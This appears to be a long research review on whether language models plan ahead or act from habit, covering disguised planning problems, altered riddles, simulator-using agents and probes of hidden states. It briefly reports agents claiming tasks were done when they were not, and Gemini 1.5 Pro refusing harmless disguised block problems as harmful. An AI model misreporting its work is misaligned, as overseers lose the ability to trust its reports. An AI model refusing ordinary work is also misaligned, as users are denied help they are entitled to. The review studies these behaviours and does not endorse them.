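The following design is an illustration, and its predictions are not results. An agent has two made-up commands, "lem" and "tov". Using "lem" sometimes earns a copper token, and using "tov" earns a glass token with the same probability. Each token is worth one point. During training, a lottery makes the agent use "lem" 90 times and "tov" 30 times. Both commands earn the same average reward per use, but the agent uses "lem" three times as often. Other runs swap the names and tokens.

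The agent then visits a market where it can sell tokens but can't use either command. In one branch of the conversation, copper tokens now sell for nothing. In another, glass tokens sell for nothing, and in a third, both keep their price. Finally, the agent chooses between the commands 20 times. Any tokens go into a sealed box, so the agent doesn't see the results.

| What controls the choice | Copper worthless | Glass worthless | No change |
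|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes | "tov" | "lem" | No preference |
| A stored value for each command | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Repetition | "lem" | "lem" | "lem" |
| A learned reaction to worthless things | "tov" | "lem" | No preference |

The experimenter also has to check that the devaluation worked. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak devaluation can make people's goal-directed actions look like habits. With a language model, the experimenter can ask the model which token it prefers in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question does not affect the test. If the model has no preference, the experimenter cannot tell from its continued use of "lem" whether it is acting out of habit.

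Two variations would make the results more informative. The experimenter could make training ten times as long, which should make a model less sensitive to devaluation if habits grow within a conversation. The experimenter could also compare one-word answers with answers given after written reasoning. This loosely resembles the time pressure in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, where people had at most 1.2 seconds to prepare each response. They heard that a character had become bored with one of two outcomes, and they had to stop responding for that outcome while still responding for the other.

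Passing this test would not show that a model simulates events step by step. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a successor representation, which stores predictions, could also pass. The experimenter could test further by announcing that the two commands have swapped tokens. The stored predictions would then be out of date, and the model would have to work out the new outcomes before using either command.

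The table's last row is harder to rule out because its predictions match those for predicted outcomes. A model may have learned from its training text how people react to the word "worthless", just as the coding agent may have learned how they react to "throwaway". The conversation mentions "lem" and copper together dozens of times, so a network that avoids any command appearing near the name of something worthless would pass the test without representing what "lem" will produce. The silent version with the market removes the word "worthless", but a price of zero is also a familiar cue.

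The experimenter could instead make the usual reaction earn fewer points. Before the market closes, a collector offers three points for every token that the dealers refuse. The experimenter then announces that copper is now worthless to the dealers. A model that only reacts to the announcement will choose "tov" and earn one point per token, while a model that works out the consequences will choose "lem" and earn three. A model might have learned a response to collectors too, so the experimenter would need several such arrangements, preferably ones unlikely to occur in training text.

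## Familiar problems altered so that the familiar answer is wrong

Most of the responses in those experiments formed within a single conversation, but a model also has responses it learned in training, such as the usual answer to a famous riddle. Researchers test whether these learned responses depend on more than familiarity by altering problems the model has probably seen many times.

Researchers can reword a problem without changing its structure. A system that works out what each action leads to should still find the solution, while one that responds to familiar words should fail. They can also keep most of the wording but change a condition on which the usual answer depends. A system that works out the consequences should then change its answer, while one that responds by habit should still give the usual one.

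### A block problem in disguise

Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, involves blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a problem in which a blue block sits on an orange one, and a red and a yellow block stand on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. A disguised version replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words, so that "object b craves object c" means that block b is on block c. Both versions have the same four-step solution.

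| Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|
| Take the blue block off the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| Put the blue block on the table | Succumb object b |
| Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| Put the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

The prompt gives the rules in the same disguised words. For example, a player can "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". This means the player can pick up a block from the table only if nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty.

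Someone who doesn't know the problem is about blocks can still solve it by working backwards. The goal is for c to crave b, which requires the action "overcome c from b". That action requires "pain" to be true of c, and "attack c" makes it true. But "attack c" requires "province" to be true of c, which it isn't at the start. "Feast b from c" makes province true of c but ends the harmony that "attack c" also requires, and "succumb b" then restores it. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, treats the two versions as the same problem.

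### Early scores and the retrieval argument

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems from a group at Arizona State University, includes versions disguised with misleading words or random strings. Early models solved almost none of these. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 found the shortest plan for none of 600 block problems disguised with misleading words, and that a version trained to follow instructions found it for eight.

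Larger models improved at the plain problems but not at the disguised ones. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested ten models on problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems and 0.8 per cent of the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8 per cent and 0 per cent respectively.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads much of this work, argues that such models retrieve approximately rather than plan. On this view, a model produces text that resembles solutions to similar problems, without working out whether each action is possible or what it changes. The result is often right when the problem looks familiar. Changing only the words removes the cues that retrieval depends on, but would not affect a system that planned. Kambhampati and his colleagues therefore recommend using language models to propose plans and separate programs to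 check them.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar fall, from 94 to 52 per cent, in a second planning domain. Given o1's higher scores, Valmeekam and colleagues called it an approximate reasoner and did not extend the retrieval claim to it. They still considered its planning unreliable, because it solved only 23.6 per cent of plain problems that needed at least 20 steps.

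### Frontier models since 2025

Later models, tested on much harder problems, have narrowed the gap between plain and disguised versions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including moving blocks, running a lift and delivering packages. Some of the block problems had hundreds of blocks. For the disguised versions, they replaced all the names with random strings. Each model had one attempt per problem, and a program checked the plans.

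| Solved, out of 360 | Standard | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure. For instance, it identified the box-pushing game Sokoban although every name was a random string, and it could then have used what it had learned about Sokoban. But recognition does not seem to explain its high score, because the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in both groups of domains, from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised.

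Corrêa and colleagues conclude that these results overturn the earlier claim that language models cannot plan. The scores do refute the broad version of the claim, in which every language model needs familiar wording. They are less damaging to the version that Kambhampati's group held by late 2024, which applied to models without training in long reasoning. GPT-4.1, which lacks such training, solved none of the disguised problems. (Whether the written reasoning itself produces the improvement is a separate question.)

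Replacing familiar names also lowers the score of a model without that training. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 block problems with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names replaced. It solved 27 problems (67.5 per cent) with the original names and 16 (40 per cent) with every name replaced, so it did not depend on the familiar words alone. The sample is small, and the scores at three quarters and at full replacement were almost equal, so the overall fall is more reliable than the shape of the decline.

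Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, disguised the problem more thoroughly. They turned blocks into the nodes of a graph, the table into a root node and the hand into a "transfer node", and described each move as adding and deleting links. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for large problems. As the number of blocks it had to bring together increased, it began to fail at about 90 in the graph version, but it solved standard problems with more than 100. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar presentation may explain part of the difference.

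### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The usual answer is that his horse is named Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday". Three days after Friday is Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer, but a model that responds to the familiar wording may still say that the horse is named Friday.

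Researchers paired 30 riddles with altered versions and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, asking for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. The models answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. In nine out of ten errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 per cent of them correctly and 50.5 per cent of the originals.

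The comparison with people is less informative because the researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants, unlike the models, had no stored answer to override. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle, some reproduced the rest of many riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is good evidence that learned answers interfered with solving the altered riddles.

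But a model that has memorised a riddle does not always repeat the original answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43 per cent of the original riddles almost verbatim. Claude answered 35 per cent of the altered riddles correctly, and Gemini answered 86 per cent correctly. Hidden reasoning may have helped Gemini. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used an extended-reasoning mode, but they ran Gemini on its default settings, and Corrêa and colleagues recorded reasoning under those settings. The other results mostly describe models answering immediately.

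A riddle also tests planning only indirectly, because it asks for an explanation rather than an action. A model that passes has derived its answer from the stated conditions, but it may not have predicted the consequences of anything it did. A wrong answer may come from a sensible guess about the user, since people who ask "How is this possible?" usually want a trick, and someone who writes "Monday" may have misremembered the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still didn't check whether the question called for one.

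An impossible goal gives a clearer case, because no plan can meet it. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 plain block problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition, for instance that block c must be on block d and d on c. The model o1-preview correctly called 27 of them impossible, but for 54 it wrote out a full plan, as it would for an ordinary problem. Following any of these plans correctly to the end would have shown that it did not meet the goal. But the model could have tried this and made a mistake, so the plans do not prove that it never looked ahead.

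### Common answers and common tasks

Familiarity may make a model more accurate when the familiar answer is right. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that training models to predict the next word should leave them sensitive to how probable an answer is, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

One such task is forming an acronym from the first letters of five words. The procedure is the same whether the letters spell "table" or "tbxle", so a program that followed it would be equally accurate in both cases. If a model gets "table" right more often, the frequency of the answer must have influenced the model. The paper predicts that the probability of the input has a weaker effect.

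The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1 for this effect and for a related one, in which models do better at common tasks than at rare ones. Task frequency had much less effect on o1 than on earlier models, but it still made a difference on harder tasks and affected how many tokens o1 used. The probability of the answer also still influenced o1.

The follow-up offers two possible reasons. First, the model writes its reasoning by the same word-by-word process, which may favour common words at each step. Second, if the model chooses among several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that leads to a more probable answer because that answer seems more plausible.

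A model could show these effects and still be calculating. When it is unsure of an intermediate step, it may lean towards the common answer, just as a person who sees "t_ble" with a smudged letter will sensibly guess "a". Sensitivity to frequency therefore shows that something besides the task's rules affects the output, but not that the model ignores the rules.

### Reasoning that returns to the familiar version

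Written reasoning can help a model notice a changed condition, but the model can also use it to explain the change away. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle resembles the rabbit problem that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, but states that the starting pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this as too trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and produced the Fibonacci numbers.

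In most comparisons, reasoning models did worse than the ordinary models they were paired with. Qwen3-32B, which can run in either mode, got 67.7 per cent of the puzzles right with reasoning off and 37.2 per cent with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3 to 52.8 per cent. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66 per cent either way, and QwQ-32B did better than its ordinary counterpart.

Overlooking the new condition does not fully explain the errors. The researchers had another language model judge whether the early part of each response took the condition into account. For Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, this happened in 84 per cent of responses with reasoning off and 96 per cent with it on, yet the model gave the right answer less often with reasoning on. The pattern resembles the gap between knowing and doing that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma 2, although mentioning a condition is weaker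 evidence of understanding than calculating the right score for a button.

The models often treated an odd condition as a typing error or a mistranslation, which seems to explain some of the cases where they overrode it. When Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors and that it must follow the instructions, its score on one set of altered mathematics problems rose from 31 to at most 40.5 per cent. It scored 85.5 per cent on the original problems, so treating odd conditions as errors does not alone explain the failures.

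Shorter reasoning helped more on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-32B solved 30 per cent of them normally and 51 per cent when the researchers cut off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens. The same limit reduced its score on the original AIME problems from 73 to 29 per cent. Many of the altered problems and puzzles were much simpler than the originals, so a model could fail by treating them as harder than they were as well as by repeating a particular solution. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

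These results seem to conflict with the planning scores, where models trained to reason did best. The difference may come from how the problems were altered. A disguise removes the words that would call up a familiar solution, while an altered puzzle keeps those words in the prompt as the model reasons. The same model could therefore work through a disguised block problem step by step and still answer an altered puzzle about rabbits with the Fibonacci numbers.

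### Misread disguises and general routines

A disguise can make a problem harder to read without changing the planning it requires. "Attack" and "pain" have strong meanings of their own, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems because it classed them as harmful. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, the additional failures came from badly formed actions and from actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A model that was trying to work out consequences could still make such errors by confusing two strange names. Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit.

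Valmeekam and colleagues tried to remove this difficulty by telling GPT-4 what every disguised term meant, for example that "planet" meant a block was on the table. GPT-4 then solved 10 per cent of the problems. It solved only about 35 per cent in plain words, so even a perfect translation would not be expected to raise its score much above that. The gap between 10 and 35 per cent is evidence that reading difficulty was not the whole explanation. But GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back, and a mistake at any stage counted as a failure.

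Success is ambiguous too, because a model may have learned a routine for a whole class of problems. Corrêa and colleagues observed that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This routine solves any ordinary block problem, and it requires keeping track of which blocks are free but not comparing where different plans lead. The models also did especially well in domains with repetitive actions, such as collecting spanners and tightening nuts, where a routine would be most useful.

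A solver can find even a shortest plan by following a routine. In one problem from Bohnet and colleagues, block b3 has seven blocks on top of it and has to go on b16, which has three on top. Moving a block to the table takes two actions, and so does moving b3 onto b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions. A solver that always clears the blocks it needs and then stacks them will find this plan without considering any other. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, which suggests that it worked through the plan in order. Bohnet and colleagues think it probably tracked how each action changed the situation, but say they cannot rule out that it was repeating a pattern.

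They also made the routine less efficient by placing two of the required blocks in the same tower, where the order of moves matters more. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58 per cent of these problems, the same share as before, but found a shortest plan for only 10 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in the simpler version. (The 21 per cent is hard to reconcile with their statement that its successful plans in the simpler version were always the shortest.) Its valid plans for the new problems were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. One would expect this from a clearing routine applied where it is no longer efficient. But long plans don't prove that the model used such a routine, because LAMA, a classical planner that searches ahead, also accepts longer plans to save time.

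## Whether agents foresee the effects of their actions

In a block problem, the prompt states what every action does, and nothing moves until someone carries out the finished plan. An agent with tools usually has to work out the effects of its actions itself. If a coding agent deletes a folder that another program needs, the error message appears only after the folder is gone. Such an agent has foresight if it predicts the next state of the environment before it acts and chooses the action because of that prediction.

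*Internalizing the Future* (2026) formalizes the difference between reactive agents and agents with foresight. A reactive agent chooses an action a with probability π(a | s), where s is the instruction and everything that has happened so far. An agent with foresight chooses with probability π(a | s, z), where z is a summary of the consequences it predicts. But the agent computes z from s, so an observer who sees only s and a can't tell whether the agent computed z at all.

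### Having a prediction, stating it and acting on it

An agent can have a predictive model without being able to state its predictions. It can also state correct predictions that do not affect what it does.

Language models can learn to state what effects an action will have. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to write out what an agent will see after its next action, in seven domains including software projects, Android phones and websites. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to reason about the size of the arrays to predict that the computer will run out of memory. *WMLLM* (2026) reports that language models generally predict well over short distances but less reliably over long ones. However, these models were directly asked for predictions, and a model may not make them when it chooses its own commands.

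*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) defines a world model by its use. A program that generates descriptions or images counts as one only when the system treats its output as a possible next state to reason about. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues distinguish two senses of having a world model. In the weak sense, researchers can decode the state of the world from the network. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, influence what the network does and carry over to new situations. They conclude that the evidence mostly supports the weak sense. The theorem that capable agents contain a predictive model doesn't show that they use it.

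Engineers can add prediction as a separate step. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), one language model reads the action that another proposes, forecasts several steps ahead and describes any problem it finds. One command in the paper's text game marks an object as the target of the task and can't be undone, so a warning is useful only if it comes before the command. The acting model must also use the warning. As with the heater that relied on a weather service, the pair of models may be anticipatory even if the acting model isn't.

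### Agents with a simulator to consult

Agents often make poor use of predictions even when the predictions are accurate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a simulator in which they could try an action before taking it. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so the agents did not have to predict anything themselves, but they did have to decide when to use it and what to do with the result.

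The agents had four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place from first-person images, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing Sokoban. The table gives averages over all four. "Consulted" is the share of runs in which the agent used the simulator at least once.

| Model | Consulted | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
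| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved. The usage figures imply 684 runs per model, so gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance, but Llama 4 Maverick's loss of eight points probably isn't. GPT-5 gained more on the frozen lake, going from 77 to 89 per cent, though apparently over only 64 runs.

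Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify why the simulator helped or hurt agents. When it helped, it mostly improved the agent's plan or understanding of the situation. When it hurt, agents often made a new plan after each simulation without making progress, or kept repeating the same actions. Some misread the simulated result or lost track of the task. Runs with more calls to the simulator succeeded less often, and average performance fell further on every task when the prompt required agents to simulate before acting.

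Some of this may have little to do with foresight. Agents probably consult a simulator more when a task is hard, which would link frequent calls to failure even if the calls helped. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, each simulated action also uses up one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates every move would have half as many turns for real moves.

The same models also answered questions about images and could use a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, while the two Llama models used it for about 37 per cent of questions. No model's average accuracy changed by more than a point. Agents tended to form one guess and use the generator to illustrate it. If the guess was wrong, the generator could reinforce it by producing a plausible picture of it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several guesses and comparing each result with the original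 image.

An agent that seldom consults a simulator may still have foresight, because it may be predicting the results itself. The losses are more informative because they show that an agent can read an accurate prediction and still not choose a better action. Similarly, Gemma 2 failed to act on correctly calculated scores. The experiment tested no models newer than GPT-5 and did not include Claude or Gemini.

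### A layout that models represent but do not use

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to build its predictive model from what it reads during the task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a structure learned this way. They placed unrelated words on the points of a line or a square grid and gave the models a long sequence in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. As the sequence went on, the hidden states for neighbouring words became more alike, until distances between hidden states reflected distances in the layout. This generally happened in all four open models tested, OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3.

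Lepori and colleagues call such a representation deployable if it causally affects the model's response, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. Their first test asked the models to continue the sequence. The models reliably wrote a valid neighbour when the sequence was part of their own reply. When the sequence was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, they often failed, although only a few formatting tokens and the start of the answer separated it from the continuation. The hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

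In the second test, the models had to use the layout for a new task. Suppose one column of the grid reads "lamp", "river", "coat", "stone" from top to bottom. After the sequence, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as "lamp" leading to "coat" and similar pairs from other columns. The model should work out that the rule is "two down" and answer "stone" when given "river". Those two words were never neighbours in the sequence, so the model needs the layout to connect them.

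The open models scored only about 40 per cent at best on a four-by-four grid. On the easier "one down" rule, picking any neighbour at random would score 33 per cent. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models scored above 75 per cent, so they could often learn the rule but had trouble using the layout. Their hidden states also reflected the layout less clearly for words in the examples than for the same words in the sequence.

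GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason in writing before they answer, had some success on lines and almost none on grids. Most of them could still continue a sequence from a grid, but that requires only pairs of words that have already appeared together, while the "two down" rule requires combining pairs in the right direction. Both Gemini models scored close to 100 per cent when the prompt included the coordinates. Hints about the size of the grid and the kind of rule also helped, but the models still made errors. Restricting written reasoning often hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but turning it off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better.

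Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so the claim that the representations are inert rests on the models' failures and on the blurred layout in the examples. They could not measure hidden states in the four reasoning models, which may not have formed a full layout. The results apply to structures that a model has just encountered. A model may more easily use something that appeared thousands of times in its training data, such as what happens to a file when someone deletes its folder.

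### Navigating a grid with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the actions and hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it moved across a grid one square at a time towards a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text. On 7 by 7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. It made no wrong moves on grids without inner walls, but only 67 per cent of its moves were right in the densest mazes.

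The researchers mirrored and rotated the grids, swapped their rows and columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the agent was probably not relying on a fixed preference such as moving right and then down. But an agent that always stepped towards the goal would also pass this test without predicting anything. That rule always gives a best move on an open grid, but it leads into dead ends in mazes, where the agent did worst.

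Another change resembles outcome devaluation. In one set of grids, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key.

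Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and did not consistently suppress this association. A habit would look like this, because the key attracted the agent even when it no longer led to anything. The effect was limited, however. In the grids without a door, the agent ignored the key in 83 per cent of runs, and taking a key that lies on one of two equally short routes does not make the trip longer.

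Probes gave some evidence that the model had an internal map of the squares. One probe correctly identified about 70 to 75 per cent of them as wall, open, goal or agent, using hidden states recorded just before the model began to reason. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but missed many walls. A simpler linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares correctly. The map's accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before the model reasoned to about 60 per cent afterwards.

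Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. For longer sequences, the probe was more accurate before the reasoning than after, getting the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases before it. Guessing at random would get all five right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

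Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a broad view of the environment towards the next action. The change may also occur because a model that has written out its route can look it up in the text instead of keeping it in the hidden states at the end of its reasoning.

On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves would have been best if the map recovered by the probe had been correct. The same was true of 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, which suggests that the agent sometimes chose sensibly from a faulty map. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good.

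None of these measurements shows that the agent used the map. The researchers tried to change its moves by inserting hidden states from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Altering a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. Altering every layer at the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so the resulting change is weak evidence about where or how the model plans.

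### Effort and the choice of goals

An agent may also foresee that a step would help and leave it out. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses towards a goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_max − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R_max is the result the model would achieve by using its abilities fully. The researchers estimated R_max by testing each part of the task separately. For example, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3 if random choices produce a 15 cm tower and its abilities allow an 18 cm one. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

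The four tasks involved up to five blocks, and in two of them the model had to measure the heights itself. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, and the models were told in the prompt that repeating measurements would improve the estimate. All the models measured each block fewer times as part of a building task than when they only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm for three of them, too close together to rank reliably. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built poor towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results only somewhat.

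This differs from goal-directed action in the psychologists' sense. A model that measured every block ten times out of habit would score well without predicting anything. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also foresee the benefit of another measurement and still score badly if its training had favoured short answers. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

When models choose their own goals, many settle on an easy one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe of two or four ingredients. Afterwards, players took a surprise test on all six potions.

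People gradually learned several recipes and often practised them in turn. They brewed the chosen potion correctly in 40 per cent of rounds and scored 64 per cent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they kept returning to easy potions they could already make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a nearly perfect test score and chose potions more like people than the other models did. Written reasoning reduced the drop between game and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, but GPT-5's choice of goals stayed much the same.

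An agent acting from habit or a stored value would repeat a potion that had just worked, but so would an agent that predicted the result of each recipe and wanted as many successes as possible. The models that failed to prepare for the test had not been told there would be one. An experimenter could separate these explanations by announcing in the middle of the game that another success with the familiar potion is worth nothing, or that a test on all six will follow.

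### Logs of agents at work

Logs of agents' commands, the results and often their written reasoning contain some episodes that look like foresight and others that look like blind routine. For instance, an agent may write that deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of some data, and then make a backup first. It may have predicted the loss and acted to prevent it, or it may have produced both the warning and the backup command as a familiar sequence.

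Failures are just as hard to interpret. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues observed agents that reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. An agent might write "done" because a report of success usually follows the last command. Or it might predict that the command will succeed and report that prediction without checking it. In the second case, the agent has a predictive model but mistakes its prediction for an observation.

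An agent that runs a failing command again and again is sometimes acting out of habit, but repeating a command can also be reasonable. If a server is overloaded, a fifth request may succeed after four have failed, and an agent that wrongly believes the server is overloaded will keep trying for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models could get stuck repeating their own output when measuring a block. They used the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, but admit that this test "doesn't distinguish between habitual and deliberate behavior".

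A log records what happened under one set of conditions. A more informative test would save the session just before the decision and continue it in several versions, as Ye did with the scheduling tools. For the folder, an earlier listing could show a backup in every version. The backup would be newer than the last change to the data in half the versions and older in the rest, where deleting the folder would lose work. The request and the word "backup" would stay the same. An agent that works out what the deletion would destroy should make a new copy only when the old one is out of date.

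## What written reasoning and self-prediction show

An agent that reasons in writing before it acts can carry out model-based control in the text it writes. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning with the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A model might add 25 and 3 to get 28, subtract that from 30 to get 2, and multiply by 4 to get 8. It compares 8 with 32 and starts again. Then it tries 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32, and stops. The text contains the options, their results and the comparison with the goal.

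A learned routine could produce the same text. If worked solutions in the training material often include a failed first attempt, a model might write one, add "let me try something else", and then give an answer it had already reached in its hidden states. Changing the target from 32 to 8 would help separate the two explanations, because the first attempt would then succeed. A model that compares each result with the target should stop there, while one following the routine would abandon a correct solution.

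A trace (the written record of the reasoning) is evidence of model-based control if its results determine what the language model does next, even if each step is a habit. Someone doing long division follows a drilled procedure, but the answer still depends on the numbers.

### How far ahead the reasoning reaches

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a chain of thought is already present in a model's hidden states before the model writes it. Three of their 12 tasks need an explicit procedure. In Parity, the model decides whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. In Cycle, it decides whether a set of links connects two points. In Subsum, it finds the last digit of the largest possible sum of a subsequence of numbers. Five other tasks involve mathematics or logic, and four mostly test knowledge or reading.

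The researchers used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks. At each position in the written reasoning, they tested whether probes could predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning from a single hidden state.

In Parity, the probe predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. The probe's probability for the right answer then jumped from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The trained model's probe had the right token among its top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but generally did worse further ahead. It predicted distant tokens better in Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

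The total length of the reasoning was also hard to predict on most tasks. Hidden states from the start of the reasoning predicted its length well on Parity and Subsum, but a model that goes through a list item by item writes about twice as much for a list twice as long, so the probe only had to pick up the length of the list. The prediction was poor on Cycle, where the length depends on the path between the two points, which the model can't read directly from the input. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short distance ahead.

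However, the answer probe is a weak test of whether a model has a plan. A person can plan how to count a jar of coins without knowing the total. Without written reasoning, the models scored close to chance on Parity, so their hidden states were unlikely to contain the answer before they had counted. The probes for upcoming tokens and total length test for a plan more directly, but they also read only one position at a time, and a plan could be spread over several.

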